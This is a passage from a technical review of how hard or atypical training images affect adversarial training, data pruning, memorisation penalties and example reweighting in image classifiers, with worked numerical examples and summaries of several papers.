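In ordinary training, the hardest images were nearly as useful as the easiest. Adversarial training with an attack of only 2/255 opened a 30-point gap in clean accuracy between the two. This is strong evidence that the value of hard images depends on the kind of training, but weaker evidence that they do harm in a full training set, where a network can learn the main patterns from other images.

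Liu and colleagues also estimated an upper bound on each network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a change in the input can change the output. At an attack size of 2/255, the bound was about 12 times as high after training on the hardest images as after training on the easiest, and at 8/255 it was about 39 times as high. Such a difference would be expected if a network has to change its answer abruptly between nearby images to fit the hard ones. The bounds may be far above the true constants, so the comparison is only suggestive.

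A linear classifier trained on harder examples provably has a higher error rate under attack than one trained on easier examples, and the gap grows with the size of the attack. For example, suppose test examples' margins average 1 standard deviation after training on hard examples and 2 after training on easy ones. Without an attack, the error rates are 15.9% and 2.3%, a gap of 13.6 points. An attack that lowers every margin by 1 standard deviation raises them to 50% and 15.9%, a gap of 34.1 points.

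In this linear model, however, ordinary and adversarial training end with the same decision boundary. The attack limits the total length of a change rather than the change to each feature, so it does not alter which boundary has the widest margin. The proof therefore shows that hard examples do more harm when the test images are attacked, but it cannot show that adversarial training makes a network fit those examples in a more harmful way.

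### Hard images as images without robust features

Lee and colleagues explain the difference with a two-class model in which a hard example has no robust feature, meaning one whose relation to the label an attack cannot reverse. It has only non-robust features and the memorisation feature.

The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Each feature is either fixed at zero or normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 and the mean given in the table.

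| Feature | Normal example | Hard example in training | New hard example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | $\eta y$ | 0 | 0 |
| Each of $d$ non-robust features | $\beta\eta y$ | $\beta\eta y$ | $\beta\eta y$ |
| Memorisation | 0 | $\eta y$ | $\beta\eta y$ |

The attack can shift each feature by $\epsilon$, with $\beta\eta<\epsilon<\eta$, so it can reverse the weak features on average but not the strong ones.

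Ordinary training can still learn from hard examples because it can combine many weak features. In an invented example with $\eta=2$ and $\beta=0.1$, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly 58% of the time, but the sum of 100 of them is right 97.7% of the time. An attack with $\epsilon=1$ changes the average of each weak feature from $0.2y$ to $-0.8y$, which makes the sum wrong almost every time. Adversarial training therefore gives the weak features no weight, so it can learn only from a hard example's memorisation feature.

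Lee and colleagues' Theorems 6 and 7 cover a classifier trained adversarially on $m$ normal and $n$ hard examples. As $n$ grows, the classifier's clean and adversarial accuracy both fall on new normal examples (Theorem 6). On new hard examples, its clean accuracy rises while its adversarial accuracy falls (Theorem 7). The table shows accuracies in percent, calculated from Lee and colleagues' formulas using the same invented numbers and a constant term $b$ of 0.5 in the classifier.

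| Hard examples per normal example | Normal, clean | Normal, adversarial | Hard, clean | Hard, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 96.3 | 81.1 | 51.0 | 44.9 |
| 1 | 94.9 | 78.6 | 56.2 | 26.4 |

Quadrupling the number of hard examples lowers clean accuracy on normal examples by only 1.4 points and adversarial accuracy on them by only 2.5. When $b$ is zero, which is the more natural value, none of the four accuracies depends on the number of hard examples, as long as there are some.

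Clean accuracy rises on hard examples and falls on normal ones, so overall it can rise or fall. Lee and colleagues estimate that more hard examples raise overall clean accuracy as long as $n^3\le\beta m^3$. For $\beta=0.1$, this allows up to about 46 hard examples for every 100 normal ones. The estimate fits their finding that removing hard images raises adversarial accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. It fits less well with Xu and colleagues' seven-point loss of clean accuracy on typical images, because the model predicts only a small loss.

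To check the definition on real images, Lee and colleagues trained networks adversarially with and without the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial accuracy on those images was as high as 100% when they were in the training set and 0% when they were left out. Networks classified many easy images correctly under attack without having trained on them. The 0% result is less surprising given that the researchers had selected the hardest images because networks so often misclassified them. But the network could still fit these images when trained on them, which is good evidence of memorisation.

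This explanation differs from feature mixing. An image of an ostrich in an odd pose could lack robust features without resembling any other class, and it would then have little value in adversarial training. If Lee and colleagues are right, a method that down-weights only images resembling another class would miss images like this one.

They also prove that an attack increases the difference between the gradients of hard and easy examples. For instance, a hard image with a margin of 0.5 has a push on the weights of 0.38, and an easy one with a margin of 4 has a push of 0.02. An attack that lowers both margins by 1 raises the pushes to 0.62 and 0.05, so the difference grows from 0.36 to 0.58. But the ratio falls from 21 to 13, so the theorem does not show that hard images gain influence relative to easy ones. Their measurements on CIFAR-10 are more persuasive. As the attack size grew, the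 error norm of the 10,000 hardest images rose substantially, while that of the easiest stayed small.

### Pruning at different attack sizes

Lee and colleagues next varied how many images they removed. They trained each network on all of CIFAR-10 until epoch 90, then removed up to 35% of the images, starting with the hardest, and kept the network's best epoch. Adversarial accuracy improved as they removed more images, up to about 20% of the training set, and then declined.

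The benefit shrank as the attack grew larger. The table gives the change in adversarial accuracy, in percentage points, from removing the hardest tenth of CIFAR-10 and from softening the labels of hard images instead. The test was adaptive AutoAttack, a faster method related to AutoAttack.

| Attack size | PGD, images removed | PGD, labels softened | TRADES, images removed | TRADES, labels softened |
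|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | +0.76 | +2.23 | +0.56 | +1.11 |
| 4/255 | +0.68 | +2.05 | −0.18 | +0.97 |
| 2/255 | −0.34 | +1.47 | −0.60 | +0.50 |

Removal lowered clean accuracy in all six cases, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. At the smallest attack size, it lowered both kinds of accuracy. This trend is the clearest evidence that the harm from hard images comes mostly from adversarial training, since ordinary training is equivalent to adversarial training with an attack size of zero.

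Part of the benefit of pruning comes from removing more images from the harder classes. Hard images are not spread evenly over CIFAR-10, and the researchers count birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs as its harder classes. Removing the hardest tenth of all images raised adversarial accuracy with TRADES from 54.08% to 54.64%, but removing the hardest tenth of each class raised it to only 54.22%. With three other difficulty scores, class-balanced removal gave slightly lower accuracy than no removal. The atypicality of individual images therefore does not fully explain the gain from pruning.

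Liu and colleagues reached a partly different conclusion about removal. They trained networks on growing numbers of images, starting with the easiest, and used a validation set to choose the best epoch. Networks trained on more images still performed better, so even the hardest images helped. Without this early stopping, adding the hardest images did not necessarily help.

The timing of removal may explain the difference. In the 35% experiment, Lee and colleagues' networks had already trained on the hard images for 90 epochs and could keep any general features learned from them. When the researchers instead removed the 5,000 hardest images from the start, adversarial accuracy at the end of PGD training was 48.81%, compared with 46.07% for the full set. Much of that gain could come from avoiding the late decline, which early stopping also avoids.

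### Softer labels or lower weights

The label-softening method is called difficulty proportional label smoothing. For CIFAR-10, the researchers measured difficulty by counting how often the model misclassified each image during the first 90 of 110 epochs, and gave the hardest image a target of 0.5 for its labeled class. An image with a difficulty of 0.6 on a 0-to-1 scale gets a target of 0.7, and the other nine classes share the remaining 0.3.

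With PGD training, softening labels in proportion to the difficulty of the image raised adversarial accuracy from 51.80% to 54.03%, and both the harder and the easier classes improved. Softening every label equally, by about the same average amount, raised it only to 51.99%, so most of the gain comes from choosing which images' labels to soften more.

Lee and colleagues also compared softening with down-weighting, in which they used the same difficulty scores to reduce each image's loss. The table lists CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent.

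| Method | PGD, clean | PGD, adversarial | TRADES, clean | TRADES, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 87.19 | 51.80 | 85.66 | 54.08 |
| Down-weighting | 86.10 | 53.20 | 84.63 | 54.88 |
| Softened labels | 87.13 | 54.03 | 85.36 | 55.19 |

With PGD training, down-weighting raised adversarial accuracy by 1.4 points but lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. Softening the labels raised adversarial accuracy more and barely lowered clean accuracy. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because a down-weighted image still pushes the network to become certain of the recorded label.

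Liu and colleagues found a similar ranking of methods in a faster form of adversarial training, which reuses each image's altered version from the previous epoch. They weighted each image in proportion to the probability of its recorded label under attack, so hard images counted less. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 44.48% with the original method to 46.15%. Replacing the fixed labels with targets that partly follow the network's own predictions gave 51.17%.

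### Giving hard images more weight in adversarial training

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training (2020)* supports the opposite policy. It introduced GAIRAT, which gives more weight to images near the boundary between classes. The paper argues that a network's capacity is limited, citing networks that easily fit unaltered images but still made errors on attacked ones after 100 epochs. It concludes that a network should use its capacity on images that an attack can easily flip. Late in training, most images already withstand the attack, and their combined gradients can overwhelm those of the few that do not.

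GAIRAT counts how many of the $K$ steps of a PGD attack begin with the network still classifying the image correctly. This count, $\kappa$, is an estimate of the image's distance from the boundary. One version of the weight is

$$\omega=\frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}.$$

With $\lambda=0$ and ten steps, an image that the network misclassifies before any attack gets a weight of almost 1. An image with a count of 5 gets 0.5, one with a count of 7 gets about 0.02, and one that withstands the whole attack gets almost 0. The method rescales the weights to average 1 and, in the main experiments, starts using them after 30 epochs. The apple-like plate would get the maximum weight, the opposite of its treatment in Benign Adversarial Training.

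The capacity argument is weaker for large networks. Xu and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-100 that reached 99% adversarial accuracy on the training set but only about 24% on the test set. The network had enough capacity to fit the attacked training images, but it generalized poorly to new ones.

In its first results, GAIRAT reached 53.76% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at the end of training on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.73% for standard adversarial training, and lost about one point of clean accuracy. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, then changed one detail of the attack by multiplying the network's class scores by 10 before computing the loss that guides the search.

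An invented example shows how this can strengthen an attack. Suppose the correct class has a score of 1, the runner-up has 0.8 and eight other classes have 0. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, and the runner-up accounts for only about 22% of the gradient on the wrong classes' scores, because the other eight together have a larger probability. Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises the runner-up's share to more than 99%, so PGD concentrates on the wrong answer that is easiest to reach. The network's predictions stay the same, because the multiplication does not change which class has the highest score.

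Under the modified attack, GAIRAT's accuracy fell to 43.89%, while standard adversarial training did no worse than before, at 52.61%. When Hitaj and colleagues compared the networks under the attack most damaging to each, GAIRAT's accuracy was 43.27% and that of standard adversarial training was 46.08%. The GAIRAT paper acknowledges that the method does not perform equally well against all attacks, and Dong and colleagues' AutoAttack results are consistent with this.

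MART, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes a different part of the loss. One term penalises the network when its predictions for an image change under attack, and MART gives that term more weight when the network assigns a low probability to the recorded label of the unaltered image. The weight is 0.9 if the probability of "plate" is 0.1, and 0.05 if the probability is 0.95. The extra weight directly encourages only stable predictions, but MART's other term still trains the network to classify the odd plate as a plate.

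MART keeps some of its advantage over PGD training under stronger attacks. In Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, it led by 2.6 points under a PGD attack but by only 0.4 points under adaptive AutoAttack. In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results with ResNet-18, its lead shrank from 3.0 points to 0.8 under AutoAttack. On clean images, MART was less accurate than PGD training by 3.3 points in the first comparison and 5.1 points in the second. Softening the labels of hard images raised MART's accuracy under adaptive AutoAttack from 52.19% to 53.18%, so limiting how closely the network fits those images still helped, even though MART gives them extra weight.

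Liu and colleagues take GAIRAT's failure as support for giving hard images less weight. That support is indirect, because GAIRAT's particular weights may have made the network difficult for PGD to attack without making it robust. PGD can also overstate the robustness of methods that limit the influence of hard images. On SVHN, Lee and colleagues' softened labels raised accuracy by 23.7 points under PGD but by only 6.8 under adaptive AutoAttack. GAIRAT's gain, by contrast, became a loss under the stronger test.

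## How the amount of data changes the answer

Whether an image is atypical depends on the rest of the training set. If a set of 50,000 photographs contains one ostrich, a set ten times as large might contain ten, and a network could then learn to recognise each ostrich from the others. More data should therefore make memorising single images less useful.

Two lines of research seem to give conflicting recommendations for large datasets. Becker and colleagues found that discouraging a network from memorizing individual images raises accuracy on a large dataset but lowers it on a smaller one. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) found in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that it is better to keep hard images when data is plentiful and easy images when it is scarce.

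### A penalty on storing individual images

The penalty builds on the random labels that Becker and colleagues used to locate memorisation within a network. Each training image gets one random label, out of 100,000 possible labels for ImageNet or 10,000 for CIFAR-100, and keeps it throughout training. An extra output layer, the random-label head, learns to predict this label from the same features that the ordinary output layer receives. It can do this only if those features distinguish the image from other images.

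To reduce this kind of memorisation, the researchers add a penalty to the classification loss:

$$L_{\text{class}}-\lambda\log(1-\hat p).$$

Here $\hat p$ is the probability the head assigns to the image's random label, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. (The paper prints the penalty without the minus sign, but minimising that version would make the random labels easier to predict.) With $\lambda=10{,}000$, a probability of 1% adds about 100 to the loss, while a chance-level probability of 1 in 100,000 adds 0.1.

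The penalty changes only the layers that produce the features. Each training step adjusts the head to predict the random labels better and the features to make those labels harder to predict. Every image stays in the training set with its true label and its full weight in the classification loss.

### Gains on ImageNet and losses on CIFAR-100

On ImageNet, the penalty raised the test accuracy of ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, by 1.5 points to 68.5%, while its training accuracy fell. Using ten heads with different random labels raised test accuracy to 69.2%.

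On CIFAR-100, even a weak penalty lowered test accuracy without changing training accuracy. Becker and colleagues found this with both a convolutional network (WideResNet-16-4) and a small vision transformer (ViT-S/4), so the type of network does not explain the difference between the datasets.

Their explanation is that a small dataset covers each class poorly. Suppose a training set has only five ostrich photographs, and four show the bird behind a fence. A network that cannot use the details of each photograph has to rely on what the photographs share, which may be the fence. With hundreds of ostrich photographs, the shared features are more likely to be long necks and bare legs.

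Near-duplicates account for part of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-100. The penalty did less harm when Becker and colleagues used Barz and Denzler's version of the dataset, which replaces the duplicated test images.

CIFAR-100 and ImageNet differ in much more than size, so training the same network on fractions of ImageNet is a better test than comparing the two datasets. The penalty improved test accuracy only when the network trained on a large fraction, even though the network memorised more on smaller fractions, where the head predicted more of the random labels. This is good evidence that the amount of data matters, because the classes and the network stayed the same.

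On ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with uneven class sizes, the penalty kept the network from learning classes with fewer than about 80 images, while results for larger classes were mixed. This fits the long-tail theory, but the researchers used a penalty ten times as strong as the best one for the full dataset, so a milder one might have let the network learn some of the small classes. The 80-image threshold also isn't general, because the penalty lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 too, which has 500 images per class.

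Wrong labels make the penalty more useful. When 10% of the ImageNet training labels were random, the penalty made the network fit fewer of the wrong labels, kept accuracy on correctly labelled training images high, and substantially improved test accuracy. Dropout, weight decay and label smoothing brought similar improvements, so the benefit is not specific to this penalty.

### What the penalty removes

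To test whether adding any extra term to the loss would produce the gain on ImageNet, Becker and colleagues reshuffled the random labels every epoch, so that the head could not learn them. Test accuracy did not improve, and strong penalties lowered it. The gain therefore depends on each image keeping the same random label. The control is not perfectly matched, because the penalty has little to counteract when the head has learned nothing.

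The penalty also moves memorisation to other layers. When the researchers applied it to the last of the transformer's 12 layers, random labels became harder to predict from layers 10 to 12 but easier from layers 2 to 6. When they applied it to all 12 layers, random-label accuracy fell throughout the network, but test accuracy did not improve. The 1.5-point gain therefore supports removing image-specific details from the final features, but it does not show that a network should memorise as little as possible.

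Random-label accuracy and the memorisation score measure different things, and their correlation across CIFAR-100 images was only 0.08. For example, a head may be able to identify one garden bird among thousands from the network's features, even though the network would have classified that bird correctly without training on it. The bird then has high random-label accuracy and a memorisation score near zero.

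On CIFAR-100, the penalty lowered test accuracy but not training accuracy. The gap between them widened, so the average memorisation score must have risen. The network still fitted its atypical images, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if a network fitted fewer of them. On ImageNet the gap narrowed, so both kinds of memorisation fell.

### Keeping easy images or hard ones

Sorscher and colleagues derived their rule from a teacher-student model. The inputs are $P$ random $N$-dimensional vectors. A linear classifier, the teacher, labels them, and a second linear classifier, the student, is trained to recover the teacher's boundary from the labelled examples. An example's margin is its distance from the boundary, so examples with smaller margins are harder.

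A probe, which is a classifier trained briefly on the same data, estimates the margins. A new student is then trained on only a fraction of the examples. It does better with the easiest examples when $P/N$ is small and with the hardest when $P/N$ is large.

A short calculation explains the result for scarce data. When there are far fewer examples than dimensions, the examples are nearly at right angles to one another, and the student's weights are roughly the sum of the examples, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. Each example adds its margin in the teacher's direction and noise of length about $\sqrt N$ in other directions. For $k$ examples with an average margin of $m$, the ratio of signal to noise is

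$$\frac{km}{\sqrt{kN}}=m\sqrt{\frac{k}{N}}.$$

Removing examples lowers $k$, but removing the hardest ones also raises $m$. Dohmatob (2026) proves in *Hard Way, The Only Way* that keeping the easiest 54% is the best compromise in this extreme case. The table applies the formula to 200 examples with 20,000 dimensions.

| Examples kept | Average margin | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0.80 | 47.5% |
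| Easiest 108 | 1.22 | 47.1% |
| Hardest 108 | 0.35 | 49.2% |

Keeping only the hardest examples lowers accuracy substantially, while keeping only the easiest raises it only slightly compared with keeping everything. Dohmatob's condition for the best cut-off implies that even this small gain requires the direction used for ranking to be within 30 degrees of the teacher's, which corresponds to an error rate below one in six. A classifier trained on these 200 examples would have an error rate of almost one in two, so the ranking would have to come from other data.

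When data is plentiful, the student already classifies the easy examples correctly, and only examples near the boundary help locate it more precisely. An inaccurate probe also limits this benefit, because examples near its boundary may be far from the teacher's. Sorscher and colleagues calculate that if the probe is off by 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further improvement, and that this limit rises to 46% at 20 degrees.

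Real networks show a similar switch. Sorscher and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 images by EL2N and trained a ResNet18 on subsets of them. Keeping easy images worked better when there was little initial data, and keeping hard ones worked better when there was more. On ImageNet, training on the 80% of images with the highest memorisation scores gave about the same top-5 accuracy as training on all of them. Most other scores did worse on this dataset. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the recorded label is among the network's five most probable classes.

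Pretraining can also make up for a small dataset. Sorscher and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet and fine-tuned it on only 10% of CIFAR-10. It was at least as accurate as the same network fine-tuned on all of CIFAR-10.

The rule is less reliable when very few images remain. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by score is generally unsuitable when at most 30% of the data is kept. Freese and Theunissen found that, at extreme levels of pruning, keeping easy images worked better than keeping hard ones, but random selection worked better than either. A small subset apparently needs a mixture of easy and hard images.

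Whether it is better to keep easy or hard examples can depend on label quality as well as the amount of data. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, trained a network on part of ImageNet, then used it both to label images and to rank them by difficulty. Keeping easy images worked better when the network had trained on 160,000 images, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. But the network trained on less data also supplied worse labels. In their linear model, even with plentiful data, hard examples work better only if the labels are accurate, and easy ones work better if the labels are poor. The ImageNet experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more data from that of better labels.

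### Training on only the hardest examples

Dohmatob proves the most extreme result in favour of training on hard examples. When $P$ is much larger than $N$, a linear classifier trained on all the data has error proportional to $\sqrt{N/P}$. Training on only about $2N$ of the hardest examples reduces the error to the order of $N/P$.

The theorem assumes that the inputs are vectors of independent, normally distributed numbers and that the true boundary is linear. It also assumes that every training label is correct and that the same boundary determines the test labels. An example's hardness is its closeness to this boundary, so whoever selects the examples must already know where the boundary is. The classifier minimises the squared difference between its score and a label of +1 or −1, with almost no weight decay.

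The best selection is a thin band of examples very close to the boundary, excluding the closest ones. Its error is about $0.23N/P$, compared with about $0.27N/P$ for keeping the hardest $2N$ examples. The table shows approximate errors for 10,000 examples with 100 dimensions, calculated from the formulas in Dohmatob's proof.

| Training examples | Test error |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 2.4% |
| 200 chosen at random | 20.6% |
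| Hardest 200 | 0.27% |
| Best band of 200 near the boundary | 0.23% |
| 200 with margins very close to 1 | 0.38% |

The last row suggests that hardness is not the main reason for the improvement. A margin of 1 is ordinary in this model, since about 32% of examples are easier. Yet training on 200 examples with margins close to 1 gives one-sixth the error of training on all the data.

This happens because the squared loss sets the same target for every example in a class, so an easy example with a margin of 2 and a hard one with a margin of 0.5 should both get a score of 1. The true direction alone cannot give them equal scores, so the classifier also uses irrelevant dimensions to reduce the mismatch. If all the kept examples have almost the same margin, the mismatch nearly disappears. Keeping examples near the boundary helps further because they are more densely packed, so their margins can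 fall in a narrower band.

Other losses may not have this problem. Sorscher and colleagues train their student to find the boundary with the widest margin, and its error falls in proportion to $N/P$ without pruning. Dohmatob associates the slower rate with losses such as the squared loss, which do not shrink exponentially as the margin grows. Most image classifiers use cross-entropy, which does shrink this way, so the theorem is weak evidence that they would gain as much from pruning.

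### Keeping an image without memorising it

The conflict is clearest on ImageNet, where the images worth keeping in the training set are those with high memorisation scores, yet penalising memorisation raises accuracy. Both can be true because removing an image also removes the features it shares with others, whereas Becker and colleagues' penalty discourages the network from storing the image individually but still lets it learn those features.

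If a large dataset contains many ostrich images, they are worth keeping because the network can use them to learn what ostriches have in common. It does not need to store details specific to one image, such as the stones at a bird's feet. If there is only one ostrich image, the long-tail argument applies, and the network may need to store that image to recognise similar ones.

In Dohmatob's model, hard examples can also help without being memorized. A linear classifier with only 100 weights cannot memorize all 10,000 examples, so hard examples help by improving the boundary it uses for all of them. In the calculation above, a classifier trained on all the data correctly classifies about 57% of new examples that are as hard as the hardest 200 training examples. Training on those 200 alone raises this to about 87%. Because the test examples are new, this improvement must come from learning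 something general.

For small datasets, the recommendations seem to conflict in the opposite direction, since memorisation helps but the advice is to keep easy images. However, the two lines of research define a hard image differently. In Sorscher and colleagues' model, a hard example lies near the boundary and gives little information about the teacher's direction. The model has no rare subpopulations, so memorising one example cannot help classify a few others that closely resemble it. The advice to keep easy examples therefore does not justify removing the only image of an ostrich.

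A more direct test would be to train networks using Becker and colleagues' penalty, both with and without the images that have high memorisation scores. If including those images still raised accuracy, their value could not depend entirely on the network storing them individually.

### Overall accuracy and typical accuracy

None of these experiments measured accuracy on typical test images separately. Becker and colleagues report accuracy on whole test sets and, for ImageNet-LT, by class size. Sorscher and colleagues also compared accuracy class by class on ImageNet and found no substantial differences in how pruning affected the classes. But these class-level results don't isolate accuracy on typical images, because both common and rare classes can contain a mix of typical and rare images.

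In Lee and colleagues' model of adversarial training, adding hard examples can raise overall clean accuracy while lowering it on normal examples. The 1.5-point gain on ImageNet likewise doesn't show which images improved. It could come from typical images, as one would expect from the argument for down-weighting, or from moderately unusual ones that the network now recognises by their shared features.

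Dohmatob's theorem also concerns overall error, but error on easy examples can be calculated separately in the model. In the case with 10,000 examples and 100 dimensions, about 62% of test examples have a margin of at least 0.5. The classifier almost never misclassifies these, whether it trains on all the data or only on the hardest 200 examples, so nearly all of the improvement is on harder test examples.

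## Whether weights change what the network finally learns

Most down-weighting methods give an atypical image a small but nonzero weight, and Benign Adversarial Training restores the full weight once the network classifies the image correctly. If a network can fit its whole training set, a positive weight may change only how soon it fits an atypical image, and training may still approach the same classifier as it would without the weights.

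### Why the effect of positive weights fades

The clearest results are for linear classifiers whose training examples are separable, meaning that some boundary classifies them all correctly. Cross-entropy then has no minimum, because scaling up the parameters of a classifier with such a boundary always lowers the loss. The parameters grow without limit during training, but the boundary depends only on their direction. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that under gradient descent this direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

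Late in training, an example with margin $m$ pushes on the parameters with a force close to $e^{-m}$. As all the margins grow, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the updates and determine the final direction. An example weight $w$ changes the force to

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}.$$

A weight of 0.01 therefore has the same effect as adding 4.6 to the margin. This matters a lot when margins are around 1 but very little when they are in the hundreds. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler argument for whole-number weights. A weight of 3 is the same as including an example three times, and extra copies do not change which boundary is farthest from the nearest examples.

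A hypothetical case shows how slowly the effect fades. Two training examples are unit vectors at right angles, with weights 1 and 0.01. The loss on each is $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is its margin. The parameters start at zero and change in very small steps. The margin of an example with weight $w$ grows at the rate $we^{-m}$, so at time $t$ the two margins are $\ln(1+t)$ and $\ln(1+0.01t)$.

| Time | Margin with weight 1 | Margin with weight 0.01 | Ratio |
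|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 9.2 | 0.67 |
| $10^{12}$ | 27.6 | 23.0 | 0.83 |

The gap never exceeds 4.6, so the ratio approaches 1, as in the maximum-margin classifier, but the ratio does not reach 0.95 until $t$ is about $10^{40}$. Soudry and colleagues prove that the distance from the maximum-margin direction generally shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$. Real training stops long before the limit, so weights can still affect the trained network. Removing the down-weighted example would leave its margin at zero throughout training.

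Nothing in this case lowers the down-weighted example's margin. The odd bird from the earlier toy model, $-0.5u+0.866v$, is more like the apple-like plate, because training on the typical bird $u$ lowers its margin. With one bird of each kind and equal weights, both margins are positive from the start. If the odd bird's weight is 0.01, its margin becomes positive only at about $t=170$, and if the weight is 0.001, at about $t=1{,}860$. If the odd bird is left out of training, its margin stays at minus half the typical bird's, so the classifier always gets it wrong.

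The theory is less complete for deep networks. *Position* (2026) notes that later research extended the maximum-margin result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every parameter by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. A deep network can have several maximum-margin solutions, so example weights might still influence which one it approaches.

### Experiments with weighted classes

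Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to separate 5,000 cats from 5,000 dogs in CIFAR-10. They weighted the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 epochs. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. By the end, they had no clear effect. Networks trained with different class weights began to converge only long after they had fitted every training image.

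Byrd and Lipton also checked whether these networks agreed on individual test images. For each of 17 weightings, they took a majority vote over networks trained from nine random starts. On average, 82% of these votes agreed on an image's label, compared with 78% of single networks that differed only in their random start. A majority vote of nine networks varies less than one network's prediction, so a small effect of the weights could be missed in this comparison.

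Three common training choices gave different results:

- **L2 penalty.** This adds a multiple of the squared parameters to the loss, much like weight decay. With a coefficient of 0.001, the weights kept some of their effect.
- **Dropout.** The weights faded as they did without it. Byrd and Lipton suggest that this is because dropout, unlike an L2 penalty, does not stop the parameters from growing.
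- **Batch normalisation.** This rescales the signals between layers. A ResNet with it still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs, but one without it did not.

The last result limits where the fading applies, because standard ResNets use batch normalisation. Byrd and Lipton could not explain why it happens. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that an L2 penalty preserved some of the weights' effect and dropout did not, but only when the training classes were balanced.

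Byrd and Lipton found that removing images from one class had a lasting effect. The network assigned more test images to the other class, and giving the smaller class more weight did not correct this. When they flipped 5% of the labels in each class, the network could still fit the training set, and the weights again had little effect.

These experiments weighted whole classes, whereas down-weighting methods target a small share of the images. If weighting changed the predictions for only a few unusual test images, the share classified as dogs would hardly change. The results are good evidence that the effect of weights can fade in real networks, but they do not measure how quickly it fades for atypical images.

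Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, show how weights affect training before their effect fades. They trained a small network on four MNIST digits, two with 100 images each and two with only 10. With ordinary training, the network separated the two common digits by step 40, but did not separate the two rare ones until step 183. When they weighted each class in inverse proportion to its size, the network made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified model, both kinds of training end at the same solution. Down-weighting atypical images should do the opposite and lengthen the period in which the network has fitted the typical images but not the atypical ones.

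### Why changing weights do not escape the limit

A method can also adjust its weights during training, for example by repeatedly raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) cover such methods in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*.

Their argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training images. Each update adds a multiple of each training image to the parameters. The example weights change these multiples, but not the set of parameter values that training can reach. If no training image is a linear combination of the others, exactly one reachable setting of the parameters fits every label, so training ends there under any weighting that brings the training loss to zero.

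Zhai and colleagues confirmed this with six MNIST images, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, fixed weights and changing group weights all converged to the same parameters. Zhai and colleagues also extend the proof to extremely wide networks with squared loss, provided that each example's weight settles at a positive value. For linear classifiers with logistic loss, weighted and unweighted training both converge to the maximum-margin classifier.

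An L2 penalty can make weighted and unweighted training lead to different final outputs, but only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training set. For squared loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that if a sufficiently wide network trained with weights and an L2 penalty reaches a training loss below $\epsilon$, its outputs differ from those of ordinary training by at most a constant multiple of $\sqrt\epsilon$.

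The toy examples show the same dependence. When the loss includes a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of the squared parameters, with $\lambda=0.001$, the margins of the two examples at right angles (weights 1 and 0.01) level off at about 5.2 and 1.7. The table gives the final margins for the typical bird and the odd one.

| Treatment of the odd bird | $\lambda=0.001$: typical | $\lambda=0.001$: odd | $\lambda=0.01$: typical | $\lambda=0.01$: odd |
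|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 4.7 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Weight of 0.01 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 3.2 | −0.4 |
| Removal | 5.2 | −2.6 | 3.4 | −1.7 |

The same weight of 0.01 leaves the odd bird correctly classified under the weaker penalty and misclassified under the stronger one. Byrd and Lipton object to this dependence because anyone who chooses weights must also find the penalty that gives those weights the intended effect.

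Early stopping has a similar drawback, because the effect of a weight depends on when training ends. Zhai and colleagues cite large comparisons in which reweighting methods did not significantly outperform ordinary training on real applications, even with early stopping. Those methods were mostly designed to help under-represented groups, so the comparisons are only indirect evidence about down-weighting atypical images.

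The theory also assumes that the network eventually fits every training example. It may not do so in adversarial training, because attacked images are harder to fit than unaltered ones. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) show in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that when a linear classifier cannot separate all its examples, the weights affect its final boundary. Down-weighting may therefore have a more lasting effect in adversarial training. Lee and colleagues' down-weighting raised adversarial accuracy in a training run of ordinary length.

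For separable data, Xu, Ye and Ruan find that weights affect only how fast training converges to the maximum-margin classifier. Convergence is faster when examples near the boundary have more weight. This favours up-weighting hard images, but only if the user wants that classifier. Reaching it sooner is no advantage when a hard image has a wrong label.

### Changing the loss so that weights last

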